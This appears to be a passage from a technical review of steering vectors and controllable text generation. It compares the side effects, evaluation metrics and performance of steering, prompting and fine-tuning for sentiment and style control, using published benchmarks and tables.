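A vector that steers a model toward cheerful text also affects the model when it does arithmetic. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured how much this harms performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also asked whether the harm grows when the model is quantised, with its weights stored in fewer bits to save memory. They steered the sentiment of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

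The same value of λ can have different effects in different versions of a model, so the researchers compared the versions at equal changes in sentiment. They usually chose half the largest change that steering could produce. At 16 bits, steering at this level lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The method partly ensures a small loss, because the researchers used a smaller change in sentiment whenever accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

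Quantisation hardly changed the performance drop caused by steering. Across the three models, the drop was 1.0 point smaller at 8 bits than at 16, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger. At 4 bits it was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval, from 6.7 smaller to 3.3 larger, was too wide to show whether the drop had changed. The vectors also changed little. Those from the 8-bit models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 with their 16-bit counterparts, and those from the 4-bit models at least 0.945.

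In one case, quantisation reduced accuracy far more than steering did. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell from about 54% to 35% when it was quantised to 4 bits, before the researchers added any vector. Steering then appeared to reduce accuracy unusually little, probably because the model had less accuracy left to lose.

They also steered the length of the model's reasoning, adding Gemma 2 9B to the three models. Unlike sentiment, length had no gradual range in one direction. Reasoning became longer by degrees until some answers ran on to the token limit. It became only 12% to 30% shorter before the models stopped answering at all. The longest safe range of strengths was 50 times the shortest:

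| Model | Highest λ with few failures | Typical activation length | λ divided by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 267 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 403 | 0.50 |

All the vectors had length 1, so much of the variation comes from the size of each model's activations. Dividing λ by that size narrows the range from 50-fold to about sixfold, which gives a useful starting point, but λ still needs tuning for each model.

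The measured effect of steering also depends on the test. The researchers added the vector only at the latest token, so a multiple-choice question that the model answers in a single step received it just once. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed flat at every strength. When they added the vector at all tokens, accuracy dropped from 80% to 36%.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), checks for a much wider range of side effects. Their test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One scores how clearly the answer expresses the requested concept. Eleven track side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful requests. The last three cover performance in other languages and dependence on the training data. The researchers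 tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with up to 500 concepts.

The overall side-effect score is the average of the eleven losses, each expressed as a share of its measure's range. PSR, which imitates a prompt using a separate strength for each token, raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2 when applied at every layer. Its side-effect score was 0.12, an average loss of 12% of a measure's range.

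Some steering methods can express a concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but none did so without causing more side effects. This result held for over 99% of a million random weightings of the measures, and for about nine in ten when a few measures were allowed to dominate. Methods trained by gradient descent generally balanced concept strength against side effects better than averaged vectors did.

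Yang and colleagues built the vectors from English text and then tested them on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the 9B model. Concept gain and relevance loss are in points out of 2. The last column compares how much the overall score improved in the other languages with how much it improved in English.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Overall gain retained |
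|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| Fixed one-line instruction | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 86% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| RePS | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 76% |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 61% |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

The concept carried over to the new languages almost completely, but the answers strayed further from the question, which would not have shown up in a test that measured only the concept. On the 2B model, DiffMean retained 46% of its overall gain. Model size may not be the only reason, because the researchers steered layer 20 in both models, which is near the end of the smaller model and in the middle of the larger one.

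Weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated score, such as MMLU accuracy on the 2B model, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a drop. A single test can improve while predictions get worse overall, so these gains are consistent with the proof that steering raises the average loss.

### Which traits a vector can express

Most of the studies so far tested a few attributes or averaged over hundreds. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) compared 36 individual writing traits, from formal tone to rhyme, using averaged vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

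They tuned each vector separately, trying whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best setting. They chose the setting at which the text expressed the trait most strongly while still scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Even so, some vectors hardly produced their trait, and others made the text incoherent. This may be partly because the first round of tuning used only five questions per setting.

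Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals worked well on both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and conditional sentences were among the weakest. Emoji worked well only on Qwen, and words that imitate sounds only on Llama. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that vectors work best for traits that models already tend to show and that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector has the same strength at every token.

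*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar divide. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which takes specific knowledge. Steered answers also strayed from the subject. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a way to check, before steering, whether it is likely to work. Across 24 groups of concepts, DiffMean worked better when the concept lay along a direction that the model's output weights could use directly. Because DiffMean is a difference of averages, it may miss concepts that the model encodes in a more complicated way.

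Sentiment wasn't one of the 36 traits, but it has much in common with the ones steering worked on. Almost any sentence can express it, and single words such as "tasty" convey much of it.

### From source examples to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues extracted and tuned their vectors on short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" They then used the same settings for summaries and emails, and many traits became much weaker. The traits weakened more in summaries than in emails, perhaps because an impersonal summary leaves less room for style. Headings and addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly on both models, while tweet style became much stronger. Some of the apparent change may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a different language model and rating scale for each setting.

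The sentiment vector of Braun and colleagues transferred better to a new task. It was built from pairs of single sentences, yet it changed the tone of summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. At moderate strengths, it left the summaries' topic and readability scores almost unchanged. The source data probably helped, because both sentences in a pair were about the same topic and the pairs covered 20 subject areas, from food to law. A vector built this way is less likely to carry a topic with it than the Yelp vectors that seemed to bring food into unrelated answers.

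### Adding several vectors

A user may want an email that is informal, sarcastic and full of emoji. The obvious approach is to add one vector for each trait, but the vectors can overlap, and their combined push may be too strong. Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of combining two vectors, scoring both the traits and coherence from 0 to 100:

| Method | Traits, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Traits, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
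|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method expressed the traits less strongly than single vectors did, by 16 to 40 points. Only averaging at equal length kept the text above the coherence threshold of 75 on both models. It rescales each vector to length 1 before averaging:

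h′ = h + λ · (1/n) · Σ v_k / ‖v_k‖

With four vectors, most methods produced summaries and emails with no trace of the traits, or even pushed the text away from them. Averaging at equal length may have failed because each of the n vectors receives only 1/n of the strength λ, or a quarter when there are four. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the total push also shrinks to 1/√n of its length with one vector, or half when there are four. This would explain why the text became more coherent as the researchers added traits. They suggest raising λ with each extra vector, which would mean tuning it again for every combination.

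## How far the scores can be trusted

Most published scores for sentiment control come from three automatic measures: control accuracy, self-BLEU and perplexity. A system can improve on any of them without producing better text. The scores also depend on which classifier the researchers chose and how they set up each system.

### Fooling the three measures

Suppose a system has to rewrite "the desserts were very bland." as a positive sentence. The table shows six possible outputs, each with its self-BLEU and the label a sentiment classifier would probably give it.

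| Output | Likely label | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the desserts were very bland. | Negative | 100 |
| great food! | Positive | 0 |
| great the desserts were very bland. | Uncertain | 81 |
| the desserts were very friendly. | Positive | 54 |
| the desserts were very tasty. | Positive | 54 |
| i loved every one of the desserts. | Positive | 0 |

Only the last two are good rewrites. Self-BLEU gives the first the same score as the nonsensical sentence about friendly desserts, and gives the second 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the source. An unchanged copy of the source gets a perfect score. Control accuracy has the opposite weakness, since a system that answered every complaint with "great food!" would score 100%.

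Using both measures together catches the copy and the stock phrase but may miss the third output, which uses the same trick as the Yelp system that put "great" in front of a sentence.

Perplexity tends to be lower, and therefore better, for sentences with common words. Suppose a language model gives each of the six tokens in "the food was very good." a probability of 1 in 10, so the perplexity is 10. If the sentence is instead "the desserts were very good.", and the model gives "desserts" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and every other token 1 in 10, the perplexity rises to 21.5. The second sentence scores worse even though it is just as fluent and more informative.

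Lorandi and Belz use a measure called SLOR, which corrects for this by subtracting each word's overall frequency:

SLOR = (1/T) · (log probability of the text − sum of the log frequencies of its tokens)

"Food" might make up 1 in 1,000 tokens of ordinary text and "desserts" 1 in 100,000. If each is 100 times more likely in its sentence than in ordinary text, the two words contribute equally to SLOR.

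The choice of fluency measure can change how systems compare. Across seven specialised sentiment-control systems, perplexity and SLOR had a correlation of −0.98, so they agreed closely, since lower perplexity is better. When Lorandi and Belz included two prompted chat models, the correlation weakened to −0.07. Text from one of them, Falcon 40B, had a perplexity of 1,911, compared with 30 for PPLM, but their SLOR scores were almost the same (12.7 and 12.9). Lorandi and Belz suggest that the scoring models may give poor scores to good but unusual text. A few extreme outputs may also have inflated the average perplexity. Such outputs affect SLOR less because it averages logarithms.

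### Why a curve says more than one number

A steering method's scores depend on its strength setting, so the scores at one setting don't describe the method by themselves. In the Yelp results from *Educating Text Autoencoders*, increasing the denoising autoencoder's strength from 1 to 2 raised its control accuracy from 36.2% to 91.8% but cut its self-BLEU from 40.9 to 7.3.

The adversarial autoencoder from the same paper had an accuracy of 57.5% and a self-BLEU of 27.4 at strength 2. Linear interpolation between the denoising autoencoder's results at strengths 1 and 1.5 gives a self-BLEU of about 28 at the same accuracy. The two systems therefore make nearly the same tradeoff between content and sentiment here, which isn't apparent from one result for each. But the adversarial autoencoder's perplexity was more than twice as high.

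Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, made the same point by running three Yelp systems at several settings each: the cross-aligned autoencoder, the delete-and-retrieve system and another autoencoder, ARAE. Compared at only one setting each, ARAE and delete-and-retrieve could seem to perform very differently, but their curves across all the settings were similar. The cross-aligned autoencoder's output lost more naturalness than that of the other two as its changes became stronger.

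A curve of sentiment against fluency also lets users choose their own balance between the two. Liu and colleagues, who introduced DExperts, plotted one for strengths from −3.4 to 3.4 and chose 3.2 because higher strengths lost more fluency for each gain in sentiment. Someone who wants a mildly friendly chatbot could pick a much lower strength from the same plot.

### Do the measures agree with people?

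Mir and colleagues also had three workers rate each of 244 outputs per system on each criterion. Classifier scores for the target sentiment correlated with the ratings at 0.52 or 0.54, depending on the classifier. For content, BLEU against the source reached a correlation of 0.43, so it accounted for only about 18% (0.43²) of the variation in the ratings. Perplexity had no significant correlation with naturalness.

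They proposed three replacements:

- For sentiment, they measured how far the classifier's probability moved. An output that goes from 10% to 40% positive gets some credit, although control accuracy would count it as a failure.
- For content, they hid the sentiment words and measured how far the remaining words' vectors would have to move to turn one sentence into the other.
- For naturalness, they trained a classifier to distinguish human sentences from machine output.

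The correlations rose only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56 for sentiment and from 0.43 to 0.48 for content. The naturalness classifier matched human judgments of whether the source or the output was more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the difficulty was that people disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement between raters on content was only 0.17, or 0.30 when the researchers hid the sentiment words.

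These results come from small systems from 2017 and 2018. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that BLEU did as well as it did only because of the kind of errors those systems made. When a weak system changes many words, it usually damages the content too, so counting shared words is a reasonable guide to how much content was kept.

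They built a test without this link. Each source sentence has two rewrites. One keeps the content but changes much of the wording, and the other stays close to the original wording but contains an error. In one example, the source headline is about China's president having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the first rewrite, the two presidents strengthen important ties over lunch. The second shares more words with the source but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

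*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) instead used ordinary outputs from newer systems, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. The table gives each measure's correlation with human ratings of content in English sentiment transfer. The first two columns are from Pauli and colleagues, who also re-analysed the 2019 ratings, and the third from Mukherjee and colleagues. In the last three rows, a language model reads the source and the rewrite and gives a score.

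| Measure | Yelp outputs from 2019 | Test with planted errors | Outputs of newer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against the source | 0.50 | −0.82 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.51 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.53 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.36 | 0.80 | – |
| GPT-4 as judge | – | – | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | – | – | 0.24 |

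The −0.82 figure partly reflects the test's design and comes from only 50 examples, so it shows how badly BLEU can fail but not how often. The 0.24 figure is more worrying because nobody designed those outputs to make BLEU fail. Newer models reword sentences freely while keeping their meaning, and self-BLEU penalises that rewording.

Hiding the sentiment words didn't help on the newer outputs, where masked BLEU had a correlation of 0.21. The judges' results also varied widely. Llama 3 70B was the best measure on the planted errors but did worse than BLEU on the 2019 outputs. GPT-4 had a lower correlation than sentence vectors but ranked the newer outputs more accurately than any other measure, with a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.27, though all of these correlations are modest.

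Judging sentiment is easier. In the English part of Mukherjee and colleagues' study, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of sentiment transfer, compared with 0.51 for a fine-tuned classifier. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.16 when giving a graded score and 0.49 when answering yes or no. A language-model judge can therefore be much better or much worse than a classifier, depending on the model and the question. GPT-2 perplexity was again a weak measure of fluency, and GPT-4 did better.

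These correlations compare scores for individual sentences. Averaging over a thousand outputs removes much of the random error, but not a systematic bias toward copies or stock phrases. The Yelp curve of Subramani and colleagues relies on a classifier and self-BLEU, so both kinds of error matter there.

### Newer judges and a harder kind of style

In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (October 2026), Jangra and de Wynter tested 32 measures in ten languages. The task was to rewrite a text in the style of another writer's sample, and a writer's style is harder to define than positive or negative sentiment. Three people rated each output on style, factual accuracy, unwanted content from the sample, and usefulness.

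Style was the hardest to judge, and no measure had a rank correlation above 0.40 with the human ratings. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.38, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.07. For unwanted content from the sample, the best judge reached 0.76.

Jangra and de Wynter argue that correlations are a poor way to compare measures, partly because they don't take account of how well people agree. They first train a small model to predict the human rating from a measure's score, then calculate

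quality = (error of a constant guess − error of the measure) / (error of a constant guess − error of one human rater)

Suppose that always guessing the average rating is off by 1.0 point, a human rater differs from the consensus of the others by 0.4, and the measure is off by 0.7. The measure's quality is then (1.0 − 0.7)/(1.0 − 0.4) = 0.5, halfway between a constant guess and a human rater.

By this standard, simple measures did at least as well as the strongest judges on style. The best single measures, LaBSE (which compares sentence vectors) and a count of copied text, scored 0.43. All the measures combined scored 0.78.

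A raw similarity score doesn't necessarily measure style. LaBSE scores rose with style ratings in most languages, but fell as ratings rose in Frisian and Japanese. The prediction model can account for this because it is trained on human ratings separately for each language, so it can reverse a measure's direction where needed. Researchers can therefore use such measures in this way only after people have rated a sample of outputs. Nobody has yet applied the method to sentiment on Yelp.

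### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Different papers use different prompts and classifiers, so their accuracies aren't comparable. Lorandi and Belz tested twelve systems under shared conditions, nine of them on sentiment control. For every prompt, each system generated one positive and one negative text with each of three random seeds.

The four prompt sets were the 35 openings from the PPLM paper, the 5,000 neutral prompts that Liu and colleagues collected, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. The overall averages weight each set by its size, so the neutral prompts account for 69% of the weight and the PPLM openings for less than 1%.

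Besides PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, the specialised sentiment systems were DisCup, Prior CTG, BOLT and CAT-PAW. DisCup trains a soft prompt for a frozen GPT-2 Large, using a classifier as a guide. Prior CTG also uses trained prefixes, which it derives from a learned map of the attributes. BOLT adjusts the logits with bias vectors that it optimises separately for each text. CAT-PAW changes the output probabilities by an amount that depends on the position in the text. In the table, "zero-shot" prompts contain only an instruction, and "few-shot" prompts add two examples.

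| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, few-shot | 82.4% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, zero-shot | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
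| PPLM | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, few-shot | 66.3% | 67.2% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| BOLT | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| DExperts | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

Which method ranks first depends on one classifier, DeBERTa, which lowers GeDi's average by more than five points. GeDi scores highest with DistilBERT, with T5, and with a majority vote of all three classifiers. The majority vote gives GeDi 97.4% and Prior CTG 92.4%.

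DeBERTa is also the least reliable of the three. Although its developers fine-tuned it on Yelp, it correctly labelled only 72.9% of the positive reviews in the Yelp polarity set. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, which implies that it correctly labelled about 98.5% of the negative reviews. A classifier with this bias will underrate a system's positive texts, and GeDi lost points on its positive texts. DeBERTa also comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, so it may suit that system's output. The top four systems are within two points of each other, too close for this test to rank them.

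### Why the scores differ from the published ones

Lorandi and Belz could match six sentiment results with published figures for the same prompts:

| System | Prompts | Published accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | PPLM openings | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| BOLT | PPLM openings | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | PPLM openings | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | PPLM openings | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| DisCup | Neutral prompts | 94.3% | 92.2% |
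| DExperts | Neutral prompts | 95.4% | 50.5% |

Four of the six scores fell, and the researchers conclude that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do. But the largest drop probably comes from an error in the new test. According to the appendix, they ran DExperts with steering strength α set to 0, which would leave GPT-2 Large unsteered. Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative.

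The scores fit this explanation. A system that ignores the requested sentiment and writes positive text with probability p succeeds on a share p of the positive requests and 1 − p of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, its expected accuracy is 50% whatever p is. All three classifiers gave DExperts between 50.3% and 50.5%. The α in the appendix could still be a misprint, but a working DExperts would be unlikely to score so close to 50% on all three.

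The DExperts result also distorts the study's overall comparison. Lorandi and Belz report a correlation of only 0.31 across eight pairs of published and new scores, including two for topic control. Without DExperts, the same figures give a correlation of about 0.74. Published scores are then a fair guide to which systems do well, though still a poor one to their exact accuracy.

Lorandi and Belz got 82.2% with PPLM, compared with the published 78.8%. The improvement is larger than those figures suggest, because they generated only one sample, while the published score came from choosing the best of ten. The gradient updates alone had scored 64.4%. Lorandi and Belz also used more of the openings and different classifiers, and their set-up may have raised the score too. They put the requested label, such as "positive", in front of the opening and removed it from the finished text. If the label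 was part of GPT-2's prompt, it gave the model a hint that PPLM normally doesn't.

The few-shot results are weak evidence of how well prompting with examples works. For the PPLM openings and the neutral prompts, the example of positive text was a sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior, and the negative one was about the size of a solar sail. Neither expresses a clear sentiment, so the examples may have led the models to produce text without the requested sentiment. That would explain why both models did worse with examples than without.

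Even the shared conditions weren't entirely equal, because the researchers kept each system's default settings, which limited DExperts and DisCup to 20 tokens, PPLM to 50, and GeDi and the chat models to 100. A longer text gives a classifier more evidence, but its sentiment also has more chances to drift.

The drops for Prior CTG and BOLT have no such obvious cause. Using three classifiers instead of one probably explains some of the difference, and the original papers may also contain errors. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) reports that rerunning published evaluations didn't always give the original results and revealed reporting errors in the original work.

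On sentiment, zero-shot Llama 2 beat four of the seven specialised systems, including DExperts in what was probably its unsteered form, and was only 1.9 points behind the best. Lorandi and Belz also conclude that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models, which is too strong for sentiment. Both chat models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence about prompting today.

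The researchers chose most of the systems through a literature search in September 2023. They used no human raters, and they didn't include any method that adds a steering vector to a model's activations. The most similar method they tested is DisCup, which steers a frozen model with trained vectors in its input. DisCup's accuracy was only two points below the published figure.

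## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a positive restaurant review from a chat model can ask for one. A steering vector is worth the extra work only if it controls the text better than an instruction, takes fewer resources, or does something an instruction can't. The same applies to fine-tuning, which usually takes more resources.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers. The storage figures assume two bytes per number.

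| | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input | Activations | Weights | Weights |
| Labelled data | None, or a few examples | Two prompts to a few hundred texts, sometimes far more | Dozens to thousands of texts | Dozens to thousands of texts |
| Training | None | One forward pass per text, or gradient descent on one vector | Gradient descent on small matrices | Gradient descent on every weight |
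| Extra work per new token | Attention to the instruction | One addition per steered layer | None, once merged into the weights | None |
| Storage | A few sentences | 7 kilobytes | About 5 megabytes | 18 gigabytes |
| Changing the strength | New wording | One number | One number | One number, if the original weights are kept |

The LoRA figure is based on a rank of 8 and one adapted square matrix in each of the model's 42 layers, which gives 42 × 2 × 8 × 3,584 numbers, or about 2.4 million. In practice, LoRA often adapts several matrices per layer, which takes more space.

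A language model can write the data for a simple attribute at almost no cost. AxBench used 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. A short instruction also adds very little computation when the model runs. Long guidelines or many examples add a noticeable amount, because the model has to process them and every new token attends to them, whereas a vector takes up no room in the prompt.

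The usual argument for steering is that its strength is adjustable. Diallo and colleagues write that prompts are fragile and have no numerical setting for intensity. But words such as "slightly" and "very" provide a rough scale. LoRA also has a numerical setting, and *Why Steering Works* found that it has much the same trade-off as a vector.

### Prompted and fine-tuned rewriting on Yelp

In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) tested whether a large model could rewrite Yelp sentences without training for the task. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, and a version of it fine-tuned on conversations. Their "augmented zero-shot" prompt contains examples of other kinds of rewriting, such as making a sentence more melodramatic, followed by a request to make a new sentence more positive. The same examples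 can therefore be reused for any requested style.

The conversational model had a control accuracy of 59.1% with a plain request, 90.6% with the augmented prompt, and 94.3% with five examples of sentiment transfer. Luo and colleagues' specialised system from 2019 had an accuracy of 85.9%. But its BLEU score against the human rewrites was 55.1, while the conversational model scored 10.4 with the augmented prompt and 13.6 with five examples.

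Reif and colleagues attribute the low BLEU scores to the model's tendency to add information. This can be a failure, for example if a rewritten complaint about soup mentions a dessert that wasn't in the original, but BLEU also penalises harmless rewording. People who rated 50 sentences per style judged the prompted rewrites about as good as those by the specialised systems and human writers.

Plain requests often failed in 2021 because the models had trouble following instructions. On the unusual styles, 25.4% of the plain requests produced no valid rewrite, compared with 0.6% of the augmented prompts. A model asked to make a sentence about an ugly dress more positive might compliment the user's writing instead.

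*Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) tested prompted rewriting with much smaller models, from GPT-2 to the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, on a cleaned version of the Yelp sentences. With four examples in the prompt, naming both the original and the requested sentiment usually gave higher accuracy than naming only the requested one, though it didn't always preserve more of the source. Subramani and colleagues steered GPT-2 with vectors the same year, but the two experiments used different data and scores.

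In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning directly. Their 1,000 English sentence pairs appear to come from the Yelp test set with human rewrites, judging by their number and by examples such as "thank you amanda, i will be back!" They used 400 pairs for fine-tuning, 100 for development and 500 for testing. They fine-tuned only base models, with a parameter-efficient method like LoRA.

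| System | Control accuracy | Similarity to source | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, plain request | 54% | 24 | 1 |
| OPT 6.7B, with examples | 34% | 63 | 28 |
| OPT 6.7B, fine-tuned | 92% | 81 | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain request | 77% | 80 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 92% | 81 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, plain request | 94% | 78 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, plain request | 93% | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 95% | 81 | 45 |
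| Smaller model trained for the task | 85% | 82 | 46 |

Fine-tuning improved OPT enormously and Llama 3 considerably, bringing both close to GPT-3.5. But the classifier that scored the outputs was right only 93.4% of the time, so the differences among systems that scored above 90% mean little.

The English ratings don't support the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuned models also did better than prompted ones in the human evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the prompted Llama 2 7B Chat 4.90 for sentiment, compared with 4.68 for a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and 4.66 for GPT-3.5 with a plain request. All three scored between 4.86 and 4.96 on content and fluency. With only 50 outputs per system, these results are best read as a tie between fine-tuning and prompting a good chat model.

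The case for fine-tuning was stronger in other languages. In Hindi, Llama 3 8B averaged 63.6 over the three automatic measures when given a plain request and 70.1 after fine-tuning. In Bengali, the average rose from 55.0 to 64.8.

### Five levels of sentiment

Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, had models rewrite Yelp reviews to match any rating from one to five stars. This tests fine control, which flipping a sentence from negative to positive does not.

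They first had GPT-4o-mini rewrite reviews at each rating level, allowing up to ten attempts, and kept only rewrites that a classifier assigned to the requested rating. They then fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a much smaller model, on the resulting pairs. Finally, they trained it with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the requested rating, using words typical of that rating and preserving the content. The table gives the average rating that a classifier assigned to the outputs.

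| Target | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Flan-T5, fine-tuned | Flan-T5, fine-tuned and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 2 stars | 1.80 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| 3 stars | 2.95 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| 4 stars | 4.37 | 4.14 | 4.15 |
| 5 stars | 4.60 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Average distance from target | 0.306 | 0.223 | 0.224 |

The prompted model put the star levels in the right order, but neighbouring levels hardly differed. Its one-star and two-star rewrites were only 0.28 stars apart on average, and its four-star and five-star rewrites were 0.24 apart. The fine-tuned model spaced the levels much more evenly, which is good evidence that a short prompt gives only coarse control of intensity.

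The average rating may overstate how well GPT-4o-mini does on neutral reviews, where it seems to do best with an average of 2.95. The distance measure uses the average rating, so a mixture of one-star and five-star outputs that averaged three stars would also have a distance of zero. On a separate score that rewards each output for matching its target, GPT-4o-mini got 0.23 for neutral reviews, its lowest result, while the fine-tuned model got 0.37.

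The last stage, PPO, did less to bring ratings close to their targets than the paper reports. Gu and colleagues give an average distance of 0.219 for the full system, but they list its five-star error as 0.037, when an average rating of 4.94 gives 0.063. The corrected distance is 0.224, no better than fine-tuning alone. PPO did help preserve the source text, raising ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, from 45.2 to 47.8.

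The comparison also put prompting at a disadvantage. The tested prompt was a single line, such as "Rewrite the following text for very negative". To create the training data, the researchers had given the same GPT-4o-mini a much better prompt, which included typical words for the extreme ratings and an instruction to keep the food, service and atmosphere consistent. The small model was trained on filtered answers to this better prompt, and its outputs were then compared with unfiltered answers to the one-line prompt. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can provide fine control with little compute at run time, but not that it beats careful prompting.

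### The missing direct test

No published study appears to compare steering vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on the Yelp sentence set with a current model. Recent work on steering for rewriting uses other datasets. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), for example, uses posts from Reddit and Twitter and tests whether a model can imitate a particular writer.

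*SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It removes one sentence from a Yelp review or a short story and has a system write a replacement with a given sentiment, from −1 to 1. The replacement has to fit the surrounding text but doesn't have to keep the original sentence's meaning, so the task is closer to controlled continuation than to sentiment transfer.

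The paper compares its own system with prompting, fine-tuning and steering with vectors from contrasting sentence pairs. Its system uses an encoder, a model that reads the text on both sides of a gap, to fill in the missing words one by one. This system did best overall, followed by Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned with special tokens that mark the target sentiment. Fine-tuning therefore did better than steering with the sentence-pair vectors and better than prompting models with up to 120 billion weights.

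The ranking of fine-tuning above prompting needs caution because VADER, the word-based scorer that Konen and colleagues also used, both labelled the training sentences and judged the outputs. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model which words VADER scores as 0.3, whereas a prompted model had to infer what the number meant. Because of limited memory, Masoudian and colleagues applied steering and fine-tuning only to models of up to 3 billion weights. The experiment is therefore a better test of small models with a numerical target than of which method to choose for a large chat model.

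### Prompting against older control methods

Several benchmarks compare the methods more systematically. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested whether control methods developed for GPT-2 still helped with instruction-tuned models. They also released ConGenBench, a collection of 17 task datasets, and used seven of them in their experiments.

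For sentiment, the models had to continue 50 openings in a positive tone. Three workers rated each continuation from 1 to 10. The plain prompt was "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment", and the researchers did not try to improve it. On Mistral 7B Instruct, this prompt scored 8.11, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE, which reweights the output probabilities with a classifier, and 7.53 for NeuroLogic, which looks ahead to likely continuations. A human writer scored 8.04.

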